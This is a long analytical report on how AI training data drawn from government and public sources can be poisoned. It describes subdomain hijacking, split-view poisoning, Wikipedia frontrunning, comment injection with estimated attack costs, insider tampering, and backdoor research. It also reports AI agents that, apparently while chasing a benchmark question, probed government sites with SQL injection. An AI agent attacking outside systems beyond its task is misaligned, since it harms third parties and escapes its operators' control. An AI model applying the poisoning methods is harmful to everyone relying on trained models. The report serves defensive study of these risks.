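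KL3M does include other text that outsiders wrote, such as company filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Filers must identify themselves and can face penalties for lying, which discourages false filings but does not prevent them. In May 2015, someone used the commission's filing system to announce a fake takeover bid for the cosmetics company Avon, whose share price jumped before the company denied the news.

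A developer who did want the public's comments would probably filter them first. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on AI policy, started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664, partly by removing exact and near duplicates from mass campaigns. Duplicates are also routinely removed from language models' training data. Removing them would catch much of a campaign that reused a few templates, but far less of one that used a language model to word every comment differently.

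Health agencies have good reason to accept reports without proof, because a rare side effect may first appear in a report that no doctor has confirmed. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System takes reports from anyone and publishes them for download, with a warning that they may be incomplete or wrong. James Laidler, an American doctor, tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and the report was accepted. A staff member later phoned him about it and deleted it with his permission, but a more believable false report, such as one of a headache, would probably not have prompted a call.

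The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a stricter check for its database of complaints about banks and lenders. It sent each complaint to the company and published it once the company confirmed that the writer was a customer, or after 15 days without a reply. This makes it harder to pose as a customer, but real customers can still submit false complaints.

A few false reports about a common flu vaccine would hardly change how a model trained on such records estimates its side effects, but the same number could dominate the estimate for a rarely used vaccine, much as four false claims distorted the figures for the small flood district.

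### False signals to public sensors

Some public sensors record whatever signals reach them. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System, but the system cannot reliably confirm who is sending. The US Coast Guard collects these broadcasts, and federal agencies publish archives of them for research and planning.

In June 2021, data on a ship-tracking website showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. The false positions could have come from a radio transmitter or from someone sending invented data to the website. A government archive that relies on its own receivers would be exposed only to false radio signals.

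An outsider can falsify the readings of other sensors without a radio. A heat source beside a thermometer raises its reading, and smoke beside an air-quality monitor does the same. But each trick affects only one station, and weather services compare stations with their neighbours, so an absurd reading tends to stand out. An attacker would have to make small changes at many stations, which takes much more work than submitting false comments. Most of the evidence on false signals comes from navigation and surveillance, and it provides little information about how they would affect a trained model.

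### Government web addresses that somebody else controls

A government web address can outlast the page it was created for. Suppose an agency rents space from a cloud company for a survey, and adds an entry to the internet's address system that sends visitors from survey.agency.gov to that space. When the survey ends, the agency gives up the space but forgets about the address and leaves the entry in place. Somebody else may then be able to claim the same space, and visitors to the government address will see whatever that person puts there, without the agency checking it.

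Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* describes a group that used such leftover entries to take over subdomains of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A subdomain is an address under a main one, as survey.agency.gov is under agency.gov. The group used the hijacked subdomains to send visitors to fake antivirus pages and other scams. Hackread's *Hazy Hawk Attack Spotted Targeting Abandoned Cloud Assets Since 2023* reports that the group also targeted alabama.gov and Australia's health.gov.au.

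In 2025, a spam operation filled a subdomain of vaccines.gov, a US government site about vaccination, with AI-generated articles. TechRadar's *US government vaccine hub, other sites abused in cyberattack* reports that there were thousands and that it was unclear who had posted them or why. Many were pornographic, and others covered everyday subjects such as restaurants and video games. 404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About...*, the original report, describes more than 62,000 articles from the same operation at an address belonging to Nvidia. The articles were written to rank highly in searches and linked to another spam site.

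A larger campaign produced over 630,000 web addresses under gov.br, the Brazilian government's domain. The security company Hunt.io discovered it in June 2025, when its analysts found an exposed server holding the campaign's software. According to the company's report, *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse* (2025), the attackers seem to have placed files on government websites by exploiting weaknesses in the sites' software or settings, but the analysts could not identify the exact flaw.

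The software gave Google's crawler a page based on a copy of a real government page, with six paragraphs of stitched-together news text and links to other fake pages. It redirected people to betting sites and other dubious destinations, so an official who clicked on a suspicious search result would not have seen the text Google had stored. A crawler collecting training data might receive the fake page or be redirected, depending on how the software classified it.

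Outsiders can also upload false documents through badly configured forms on government websites. A public body may invite people to attach a document to an application, then store the file at a public web address where search engines and crawlers can find it. In 2023, John Scott-Railton of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found PDF advertisements for hacking services on the websites of several US states, counties and universities. A form that accepts only PDFs may block malicious programs, but people can still use it to upload false text.

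These campaigns were meant to attract search traffic, and none of the reports on them traces the planted text into a training corpus. There were so many pages that web crawlers very likely saved some, but a saved page still has to pass a developer's filters. An English-language corpus would exclude most of the Brazilian pages because they are in Portuguese.

There is better evidence that AI systems read such text while answering questions. 404 Media found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, had described a nonexistent cat café in Portland as "a popular destination for cat lovers". The description came from pages by the same spam operation.

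Official addresses would be more useful to an attacker if developers treated them as a sign of quality. A developer who collected every page under .gov would also collect any spam hosted there at the time. A developer who downloads documents through an official interface, as Kandpal and colleagues did with GovInfo, avoids this spam because abandoned subdomains are not part of that service.

### Lapsed addresses in a dataset

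An abandoned domain can also affect a dataset compiled years earlier. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive or might infringe copyright. Each developer who uses the list downloads the images again. If a listed domain lapses, anyone can buy it and replace the images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the person who made the list and the developer who uses it see different things at the same address.

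Researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two widely used datasets, LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000). On the day COYO-700M was released in 2022, about 0.1% of its images were already at lapsed web addresses that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. Some of those addresses had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the dataset.

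To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed addresses from each of ten datasets and recorded incoming requests. They served no images, so they poisoned nobody's data. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, about one in 400,000, without changing the captions. They then trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter treat a harmless image as obscene more than 90% of the time.

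Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for addresses that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset, the only real match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, though they could inspect only a sample of its addresses. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, short codes that let a developer detect a changed file. Three newer datasets came out without hashes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) still described split-view poisoning as a viable threat, even from attackers with few resources.

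Many public projects use .org or .com addresses, which anyone can buy if they lapse. Outsiders cannot do this with .gov addresses, because only US public bodies can register them. Portals such as data.gov and data.gov.uk mostly hold descriptions of datasets and links to files on other servers, much like the lists that Carlini and colleagues studied. A link in an official catalogue could therefore lead to a file that an outsider now controls. The study did not cover government catalogues, so it is unclear how often this happens.

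### Edits timed before a snapshot

An attacker can place false data on a site that anyone can edit without owning its web address, but moderators may soon undo the change. Wikipedia's editors reverse most vandalism quickly. But developers usually train on a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a false edit is in place when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues called this attack frontrunning.

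The attack depends on predicting when the program will copy each article. Copying the English Wikipedia took nearly a day. The program copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually use earlier snapshots to predict, to within about an hour, when it would reach a given article.

An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early may be reversed before the program arrives. For each article, the chance of success is

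B × (1 − R)

where B is 1 if the edit comes before the snapshot and 0 if it comes after, and R is the probability that somebody reverses the edit in between. The researchers averaged this over all articles and chose the timing that gave the highest result. They estimated that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

That estimate was cautious about timing. The researchers did not know exactly when the program had copied each article, so they treated any edit after the earliest possible time as too late, and gave editors until the latest possible time to reverse it. But the figure was far too high in another respect, because Wikipedia would block an account that vandalised hundreds of thousands of articles. It is best read as the chance that a single well-timed edit would succeed. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English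 one, and the estimate for the most exposed was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves and used only public records of past ones.

Frontrunning is probably less important for government data, because few public bodies let strangers edit their pages. The nearest equivalent is a site that publishes submissions quickly and that somebody else copies on a schedule. For example, the Moravian team's program collects new material from Regulations.gov every hour, so its copy might already contain a false comment by the time an agency took it down the next day.

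### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Wikipedia is an attractive target because so many developers use it, but it is a small part of what they collect. Graf and colleagues note that it accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. They estimated an attacker's chances on ordinary web pages instead, by posting in the comment sections below articles and blog posts. They split the probability that a planted comment ends up in a corpus into three parts:

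P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the probability that a page has a comment section. P(captured) is the probability that a comment on such a page remains after a program extracts the plain text. P(not filtered) is the probability that the page then passes the developer's filters.

For the first part, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the saved pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real sites, and then ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The poisoned comment survived extraction in 71.9% of cases.

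The pages then went through Dolma 3's filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of them. A check that the text was in English kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying these gives 5.5%. The probability for the whole process is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or 192,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues themselves give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

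The filters judge whole pages, so a planted comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones. Having a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve their survival.

By the same formula, buying more advertisements would not help an attacker, because P(captured) is practically zero. Advertisers pay to place their own text on other people's pages, but advertisements load through scripts that Common Crawl does not run. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found that about 93% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When they revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts, most of the advertisements appeared,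 but inside frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The few slots that did contain text held only Google's automatic suggestions and stray computer code.

The figure of 192,000 attempts may be too low, because a page that displays comments does not necessarily accept them from strangers. In a separate count, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If only those pages count as injectable, the number of attempts rises to over 800,000. Even that number does not account for spam filters that run on a site's server, which the researchers could not see.

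The 250 documents in the backdoor experiments were also much longer than a typical comment. They averaged about 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text. The gibberish in the documents might also be lost before training, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

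But an attacker has no reason to choose pages at random. Anyone can see whether a page has comments, so an attacker could skip the 96.6% that have none. Some pages are also much more likely than others to end up in a corpus. The table shows how choosing pages deliberately changes the calculation. Only the first row uses measured values throughout. The other rows are illustrations, and the 100% values in them are assumed.

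| Where the attacker posts | Accepts the text | Survives extraction | Passes the filters | Attempts for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages | 3.4% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 192,000 |
| Only pages that take comments | 100% | 71.9% | 5.5% | 6,300 |
| Pages that take comments and that a developer is sure to keep | 100% | 71.9% | 100% | 350 |
| A collection of public submissions that a developer uses whole | 100% | 100% | 100% | 250 |

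The difficulty in the first row comes mostly from not knowing which pages a developer will use. A government source can remove much of that uncertainty because its address is public and a developer may have named it in a paper. The last row would apply to a developer who trained on every comment in a docket, the official file for a proposed rule, without removing duplicates or checking quality. The Common Pile's developers did not train this way, and most government pages have no comment section.

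An attacker also has to place enough text to influence the model. In the experiments on rival companies, shifting the largest model's preferences by 11.2 percentage points took about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or about 10,000 comments of average length. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million random pages to place that many comments. That is close to the number of fake comments that the broadband industry's campaign sent to the FCC.

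Instruction tuning, the later fine-tuning on clean conversations, then reduced the shift from 11.2 points to 2.3. With a hundred times as much poison, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. At that higher rate, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The researchers had written most of the poisoned texts as labelled exchanges between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. When they removed the labels, so that the poison looked more like ordinary comments, the largest model showed no shift after tuning.

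## Tampering by insiders and intruders, and unlogged official changes

Someone who can edit an agency's records can get false text into a training corpus more easily than an outsider who posts it on random web pages, who usually fails. Developers already want the agency's records and have little reason to filter them out. Staff, contractors and software suppliers have this access as part of their jobs, and intruders sometimes steal it.

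### The path of a record inside an agency

The disaster agency's flood claims typically go through six steps before a developer downloads them, and different people can change them at each step.

| Step | What happens to the claim | Who can change it | Where the original may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | An inspector records the cost of the damage | The homeowner or the inspector | Photographs and receipts |
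| Labelling | A clerk enters the district and the cause | The clerk, or a contractor's staff | The inspector's form |
| Cleaning | A program removes duplicates and apparent errors | Analysts, and whoever writes the program | The uncleaned file |
| Storage | A database holds the claim, often on a contractor's servers | Administrators, contractors, or intruders with their passwords | Older backups |
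| Release | Staff export the data to a public file | Web staff, contractors or intruders | The internal database |
| Mirror copies | Archives and universities save the public file | The staff of each archive, or intruders there | The agency's file and other mirrors |

Software suppliers can affect every step because agencies use their programs throughout. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. The news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that nearly 18,000 customers may have received the code. The attack reportedly compromised communications at the Treasury and Commerce departments.

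Changes made before the data is copied are the hardest to find. If an inspector records $100,000 for a $10,000 repair, the database, the public file and every mirror will contain the false figure, so comparing them won't expose it. If someone changes only the public file, the agency can find the change by checking the file against the database.

In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an tampered with air-quality data as it was being collected. They blocked the monitors' intakes with cotton gauze to lower the pollution readings, and a court later jailed them. A model trained on those readings would have learned that the air was cleaner than it was.

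A person cleaning a dataset can distort it without editing any claim. For example, a rule that discards claims below $5,000 as probable errors would raise the average, but a reviewer who checked the remaining claims against the inspectors' forms would find them all accurate.

When a dataset is released, its description can be distributed separately from the data. US federal agencies keep lists of their datasets' titles and descriptions, and the national portal Data.gov regularly collects these lists, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*. A description changed in an agency's list would therefore reach Data.gov without anyone tampering with the portal.

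### Why altered values are hard to notice

Adding four false flood claims would leave the agency with 204 rows instead of 200. Each new row would need a claim number, a homeowner and an address, and an auditor could find that the agency had never paid those claims. Changing the amount in an existing row leaves the number of rows the same and the rest of the row genuine. The auditor could still catch the change by comparing each recorded amount with the payment, but that takes more work than counting rows.

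Some alterations also leave the totals unchanged. Suppose the small district, whose 20 claims average $10,000, has four claims of $4,000 each, and other districts have four claims of $24,000 each. If someone swaps these amounts, the small district's average rises to $14,000, but the agency's overall total and average stay the same, and no single amount looks unusual.

Developers would struggle to notice such changes because many see only the version they downloaded. A developer who had kept an older copy would still have to work out whether a new figure came from tampering or an ordinary correction, because agencies revise many statistics as better information arrives.

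Small alterations to data are harder to discover than theft or deletion. Thieves often reveal a theft themselves by demanding a ransom or offering the data for sale, and copying a large database creates network traffic that a monitoring system can flag. Deletion disrupts the services that use the data, but those services keep working after a small alteration.

US government incidents in 2026 fit this pattern. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) lists several, mostly thefts and outages. Hackers allegedly stole information on every FBI employee, others took down a platform used by all federal bankruptcy courts, and the Department of Agriculture had to take payment systems offline. Greig mentions no altered records. Alteration may also be rare, since criminals can sell stolen data more easily than they can profit from a false statistic.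 The list covers only discovered incidents, so it cannot show whether alteration is rare or mostly goes unnoticed.

### Incidents involving insiders and intruders

In the clearest confirmed case, insiders deleted data. The US Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes the case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. Over the next several hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and other charges in May 2026.

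Some of the losses were permanent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites Bloomberg's reporting that some agencies lost all public-records requests from a period of several days, and another lost a month's worth. Prosecutors said that one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. The brothers wanted revenge and made no effort to limit the damage. With the same access, they could probably have edited individual records instead, and the agencies would have had much less reason to look for changes.

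One report describes altered official records, but it has not been publicly confirmed. In 2025, intruders broke into the electronic filing system of the US federal courts. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Actor's Hack of Court System Risks Law Enforcement Data* (2025) reports that a foreign adversary gained access to sealed records in at least three federal circuits, the courts' regional divisions. CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System* reports that an anonymous source told Politico the breach had also led to illegal changes in about a dozen court dockets, the lists of filings in each case. The judiciary acknowledged sophisticated attacks on the system, but its statement gave no details of their timing or scope, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach*.

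A dozen altered dockets would make little difference to a general model trained on millions of court cases, such as those in the Common Pile. They might matter more to a model built to predict how long cases take or how they end, especially if the changes all affected one rare type of case.

It is too early to know whether intruders altered records in the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, missing people and stolen property that police across the US use. *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from 21 November, reports that the FBI declined to comment and that the scope of the apparent hack was unclear. Two days later, Greig still described the breach as unconfirmed.

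Leaked passwords can give an outsider an administrator's powers. A contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public folder on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that they stayed there for almost six months. They included administrator credentials for three government cloud servers and unencrypted passwords for dozens of internal systems. Schneier on Security's *CISA Security Leak* (2026) adds that the folder contained files on how the agency builds, tests and deploys its software, which could help an attacker tamper with data through a program.

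The security company GitGuardian found the folder by scanning public code. Nine of its automated alerts went unanswered, and CISA took more than 48 hours to cancel some of the most important credentials after KrebsOnSecurity contacted it. CISA says its logs show that nobody used the credentials outside its own systems and that no customer or mission data leaked. It could reach this conclusion only because it had kept detailed logs. If that is right, no outsider used the credentials to change data either.

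Such logs may not always exist. In 2025, a security specialist at the National Labor Relations Board alleged that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken gigabytes of data from case files. According to KrebsOnSecurity's summary, they allegedly used short-lived accounts designed to leave few traces of network activity. The allegation is about copying data, but investigators would also struggle to tell whether such an account had changed anything.

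AI agents have recently become another kind of intruder. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported in September that while OpenAI was testing its agents, they had targeted the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and of the Education and Commerce departments. A few days later, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which described two failed attempts to attack government databases.

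On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education site that holds civil rights statistics about schools. In one request, they attempted SQL injection, which puts part of a database command where a site expects an ordinary value, such as a state's number. If the site doesn't check its input, the database may run the command. The agents added a condition that is always true, apparently to get around the site's normal filters.

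The agents seem to have been looking for the answer to a test question about school counsellors and racial bullying. The question came from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that measures how well AI systems find obscure facts online, so the agents were probably not told to hack anything. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai".

The second site belonged to Library and Archives Canada. Of 899 requests related to divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 contained attack code. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled earlier activity they had linked to the company.

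Neither attempt appears to have changed any data. Cable and colleagues found no case where the agents reached non-public information, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that officials in both countries saw no sign of compromise. The agents were also trying to read records, not change them. SQL injection can change records only if the website has permission to write to the database. A site that only publishes statistics rarely needs that permission, so agencies can remove it.

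### Unlogged changes to US health datasets

The best-documented changes to government data came through official channels. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) examined 232 US public health datasets that had changed between late January and late March 2025. The datasets came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the CDC's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services.

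Freilich, a law professor, and Kesselheim, a professor of medicine, compared each dataset with an earlier copy in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages. They used Microsoft Word's comparison tool and reviewed the differences by hand. They left out datasets that agencies update regularly, according to Galvin in *Trump officials 'secretly' changed US health data in 'gender ideology' crackdown*.

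The paper reports substantial alterations in 114 datasets, or 49%. In 106 of these, "sex" had replaced "gender". The change was logged or otherwise disclosed in only 15 of the 114. According to the paper's breakdown, quoted by Mather (2025) in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, 89 alterations affected how the data was classified, such as column headings, and 25 affected descriptions, such as tags and introductions.

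In one example, a dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2021 stayed the same from its publication in 2022 until 5 March 2025, when "gender" became "sex" in its title, its description and the name of a column. Its change log was still empty on 1 May.

The Journalist's Resource reports that "social determinants of health" was also changed to "non medical factors" in four datasets. A question about whether trials of treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder were "gender diverse" became one about whether they included men and women. The alterations became more frequent, with 4% of them made in late January and 72% in March.

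The study compared only words, so it doesn't show whether anyone falsified a health statistic. The 49% figure describes datasets that had changed during those two months and had an archived copy, not all federal health data, and Freilich and Kesselheim warn that their sample may not be representative.

Agencies did not confirm or explain the changes. The likely reason is an executive order that President Trump signed on his first day in office. It set a national policy of recognising two sexes, male and female, and told agencies to remove messages that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". The administration presented the order as restoring "biological truth" to government. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new label made the wording more consistent, because the old version had used both "gender" and "sex" for the same data.

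Critics object to both the labels and the secrecy. Sex usually refers to biological characteristics and gender to social roles and identity. Some people answer a survey differently depending on which word it uses, so labeling answers to a question about gender as "sex" misdescribes the data. Freilich told The Journalist's Resource that this can lead researchers to wrong answers and damages trust in federal data. Michelle Kaufman, who studies gender and health at Johns Hopkins University, has advised students to consider datasets from outside the US government.

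The effect on an AI model would depend on how a developer used the data. A model trained on one relabelled table would learn the same relationships as before if the numbers had not changed. The damage might be greater if a developer combined several tables and merged a column that recorded sex with one that recorded gender, because both now had the same heading. A language model might learn the new wording from dataset descriptions, but these would be a tiny part of its training text.

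### Removed datasets and unexplained outages

Agencies also took whole datasets offline. The Journalist's Resource, citing a separate paper that Freilich co-wrote, reports that the CDC removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February 2025. Galvin notes that a court order led the government to restore most of the data it had removed from federal websites. A developer who collected data during those weeks could therefore have had a different training set from one who collected it before or after.

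The U.S. government withheld data for policy reasons before 2025. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* (Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, 2025) cites laws from 1996 and 2003 that blocked funding and data sharing for research on gun violence. Those laws were public, but some of the recent gaps have no known cause.

In August 2025, a federal website that lists the information agencies plan to collect went offline. Schneider (2025) reports in *Federal websites are going dark* that the government restored only part of it within a week, and that data after 1 August was missing. Chris Dick, a former Census Bureau official who helps monitor federal datasets, said nobody was sure whether the cause was a technical problem after staff cuts or "something more nefarious".

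### How missing logs help an attacker

Security specialists say that data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authority. By this definition, an official who relabels a column on the president's orders does not violate the data's integrity, even if the new label is misleading, but an intruder who corrects an error does. Whether the 2025 changes were good policy is therefore a separate question from whether they made government data less secure.

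Undocumented revisions, which are changes a publisher makes to its published data without logging or announcing them, make tampering harder to identify. Of the 114 datasets with substantial alterations, 99 carried no notice of the change. If an intruder had secretly altered one more, anyone comparing the datasets with archived copies would have found 100 unexplained changes and no record showing which one was malicious. If the agencies had logged all their own changes, only the intruder's would have been unexplained.

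The same problem can affect people inside an agency. An employee who noticed an altered heading in March 2025 could easily have assumed that a colleague had changed it to comply with the order. An agency with good internal logs could check, but an outside developer could not see them. Public logs help only if an intruder cannot add false entries, and preventing that is one purpose of signing the logs.

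Freilich and Kesselheim propose independent copies of federal datasets, routine checks against archived versions, and full version tracking inside agencies, according to PsyPost. Volunteers and universities have already made many copies. A team at Harvard's law library has released more than 311,000 datasets that it collected in 2024 and 2025.

Archived copies can reveal a change only if someone saved the data beforehand, and many of the datasets Freilich and Kesselheim might have studied had no archived version. Comparing numbers as well as words would also produce far more differences to explain, particularly in the regularly updated datasets that the study left out.

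## Why the threat may be greater for data from public institutions

Government data may be at greater risk of poisoning than other data for several reasons. People trust official sources, many official figures have no independent check, and their formats and release dates are public. Many models may learn from the same dataset, and the agency that publishes it may run old systems with few staff. The models guide important decisions, and hostile states have a motive to interfere with them. Dishonest employees, stolen passwords and abandoned web addresses do not by themselves put government data at greater risk, because private companies have the same problems.

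These reasons affect different parts of the risk, which can be written as

risk = P(attempt) × P(success) × harm

An attack succeeds if poisoned records reach a model and change its behaviour. Suppose an attack on an official dataset is a hundred times less likely to succeed than one through ordinary web pages, but would do a thousand times as much harm. If attackers tried both equally often, the official dataset would carry ten times the risk. There is too little evidence to estimate the real numbers, but separating the reasons an attack might work from the reasons it would matter is still useful.

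### Trust in official sources

Security agencies advise developers to get data from authoritative sources, and developers who follow this advice may check official data less carefully. Some developers choose documents because a government published them, but Kandpal and colleagues did so largely for copyright reasons and filtered the government documents along with everything else.

A government address may not do much to help a page on the open web get through the filters used to select training data. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested select pages by features of their text, such as language and repetition. Meta's filter for Llama 1 kept pages that resembled those cited in Wikipedia articles. This probably helped government pages, which Wikipedia often cites, but it would have helped newspapers too. A test could run government pages and similar private ones through the same filters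 and compare how many pass.

Lists of banned websites give official pages a clearer advantage. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual language model whose developers removed domains with unsafe or low-quality content and domains under EU sanctions. A ministry's website is unlikely to be on such a list, so a false page there would pass this check.

Even an accurate list of bad websites reveals little about individual pages. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages, from news sites, blogs, government sites and others, and marked each page that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of these pages, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives as the listed propaganda outlets.

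Judging the text itself worked better, but the best language model reached an F1 score of only 0.73. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged pages that supported propaganda and the share of propaganda pages that the model flagged. A wrong payment rate on a benefits page would probably be harder to catch, because the wording would look normal.

Trust can also protect official data. Benefits advisers and lawyers use government pages every day and complain when they find mistakes, so an error on a popular page might not last long. A table that few people read has much less of this protection.

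### Figures with no second source

Many official figures have no independent equivalent. Only one body runs a country's census, and only the tax authority sees everyone's tax returns. If somebody changes the published figures, an outside developer may have nothing to compare them with.

A second source of data can expose false records and dilute their effect. In the small flood district, four false claims among 20 genuine ones raised the prediction from $10,000 to about $26,670. Suppose private insurers had records of another 200 genuine claims there, also averaging $10,000. A developer who compared the two sources' averages would see that something was wrong. One who simply combined the records would get a prediction of about $11,790.

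A second source can reveal that official figures are wrong, as it did with inflation in Argentina. From 2007, the government interfered with the national statistics agency, which then published implausibly low figures. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that annual inflation was above 20% over the next few years, while the official average was about 8%. He could do this because shops display their prices, whereas nobody outside the tax authority could have repeated a count of tax returns.

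A government can also be one of the main sources of text in a language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models, against a database of state media. In several languages with little text online, state media made up a substantial share of the data, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur. A model trained on Uyghur text therefore has relatively little other material to offset what state media publish.

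The lack of a second source is probably the best reason for special concern about official data, but some official data does have one. One country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports, and researchers can check some ground measurements against satellite data. Private data can have the same weakness, since outsiders often cannot check a company's sales records.

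### Public schedules and shared datasets

Statistical agencies announce many release dates in advance, and a new table usually has the same columns as the last one. An intruder could use this information to write plausible false rows, or to change a file just before developers were likely to download it.

I find this the weakest of the seven reasons. As with timed edits to Wikipedia, a known schedule helps only an attacker who can also change the data. Predictable releases also help defenders, because a file that changes between scheduled releases looks suspicious. Keeping formats secret would mostly make it harder for honest outsiders to find errors.

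A single successful attack can do more harm when several models share a dataset. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls this "one-to-many" risk. For example, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Nvidia's FourCastNet and Google DeepMind's GraphCast were all trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. A subtle error in ERA5 could therefore affect models from several companies.

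Many of Hershkovitz's examples, however, involve shared models. If several agencies adapt the same public language model, its hidden flaws could affect visa applications in one agency and fraud checks in another. The poisoned data might have come from an ordinary website, in which case securing the agencies' own data would not prevent the attack.

Having many users also makes discovery more likely. If each of N developers has an independent chance p of noticing a false record, the chance that at least one of them notices is

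1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of catching a poisoned record, the chance that at least one of twenty catches it is 64%. But developers often use similar checks, so they may all miss the same record. And a discovery helps the other developers only if they hear about it before they finish training.

### Old systems and small teams

Public bodies often struggle to replace old software and hire security specialists. In January 2025, the UK's National Audit Office reported that one in three government cybersecurity roles were vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. FedTech's *Data Poisoning Threatens AI's Promise in Government* (2025), an opinion article, argues that agencies and their partners are poorly equipped to detect contaminated data, but gives no figures.

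Newer systems are not necessarily safe. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, describes a reported breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The US military was approaching a 2027 deadline for "zero trust", which requires systems to verify every request, even from inside the network. Experts told Bernstein that zero trust is a changing goal rather than a finished state.

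None of this shows that government systems are less secure than private ones. A small charity or local newspaper may have no security staff, and its pages can enter a training corpus too. A useful comparison would also need to measure how often intruders change data, because an old system that leaks records may still prevent intruders from changing them.

### Decisions that feed back into the records

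A poisoned model can affect the data that later models learn from. Suppose a benefits agency makes 1,000 fraud inspections a year in each of two districts, A and B, and finds fraud in 5% of them, so its records contain 50 fraud cases from each district. If an attacker adds 20 false cases for district A, the records will contain 70 cases from A and 50 from B.

The agency uses a model that assigns inspections in proportion to recorded fraud. District A has 70 of the 120 recorded cases, so it gets 583 of the 1,000 inspections, and inspectors find about 29 new cases there. In district B, which gets the other 417, they find about 21. The new cases are all genuine, but they repeat the false difference between the districts because district A was inspected more.

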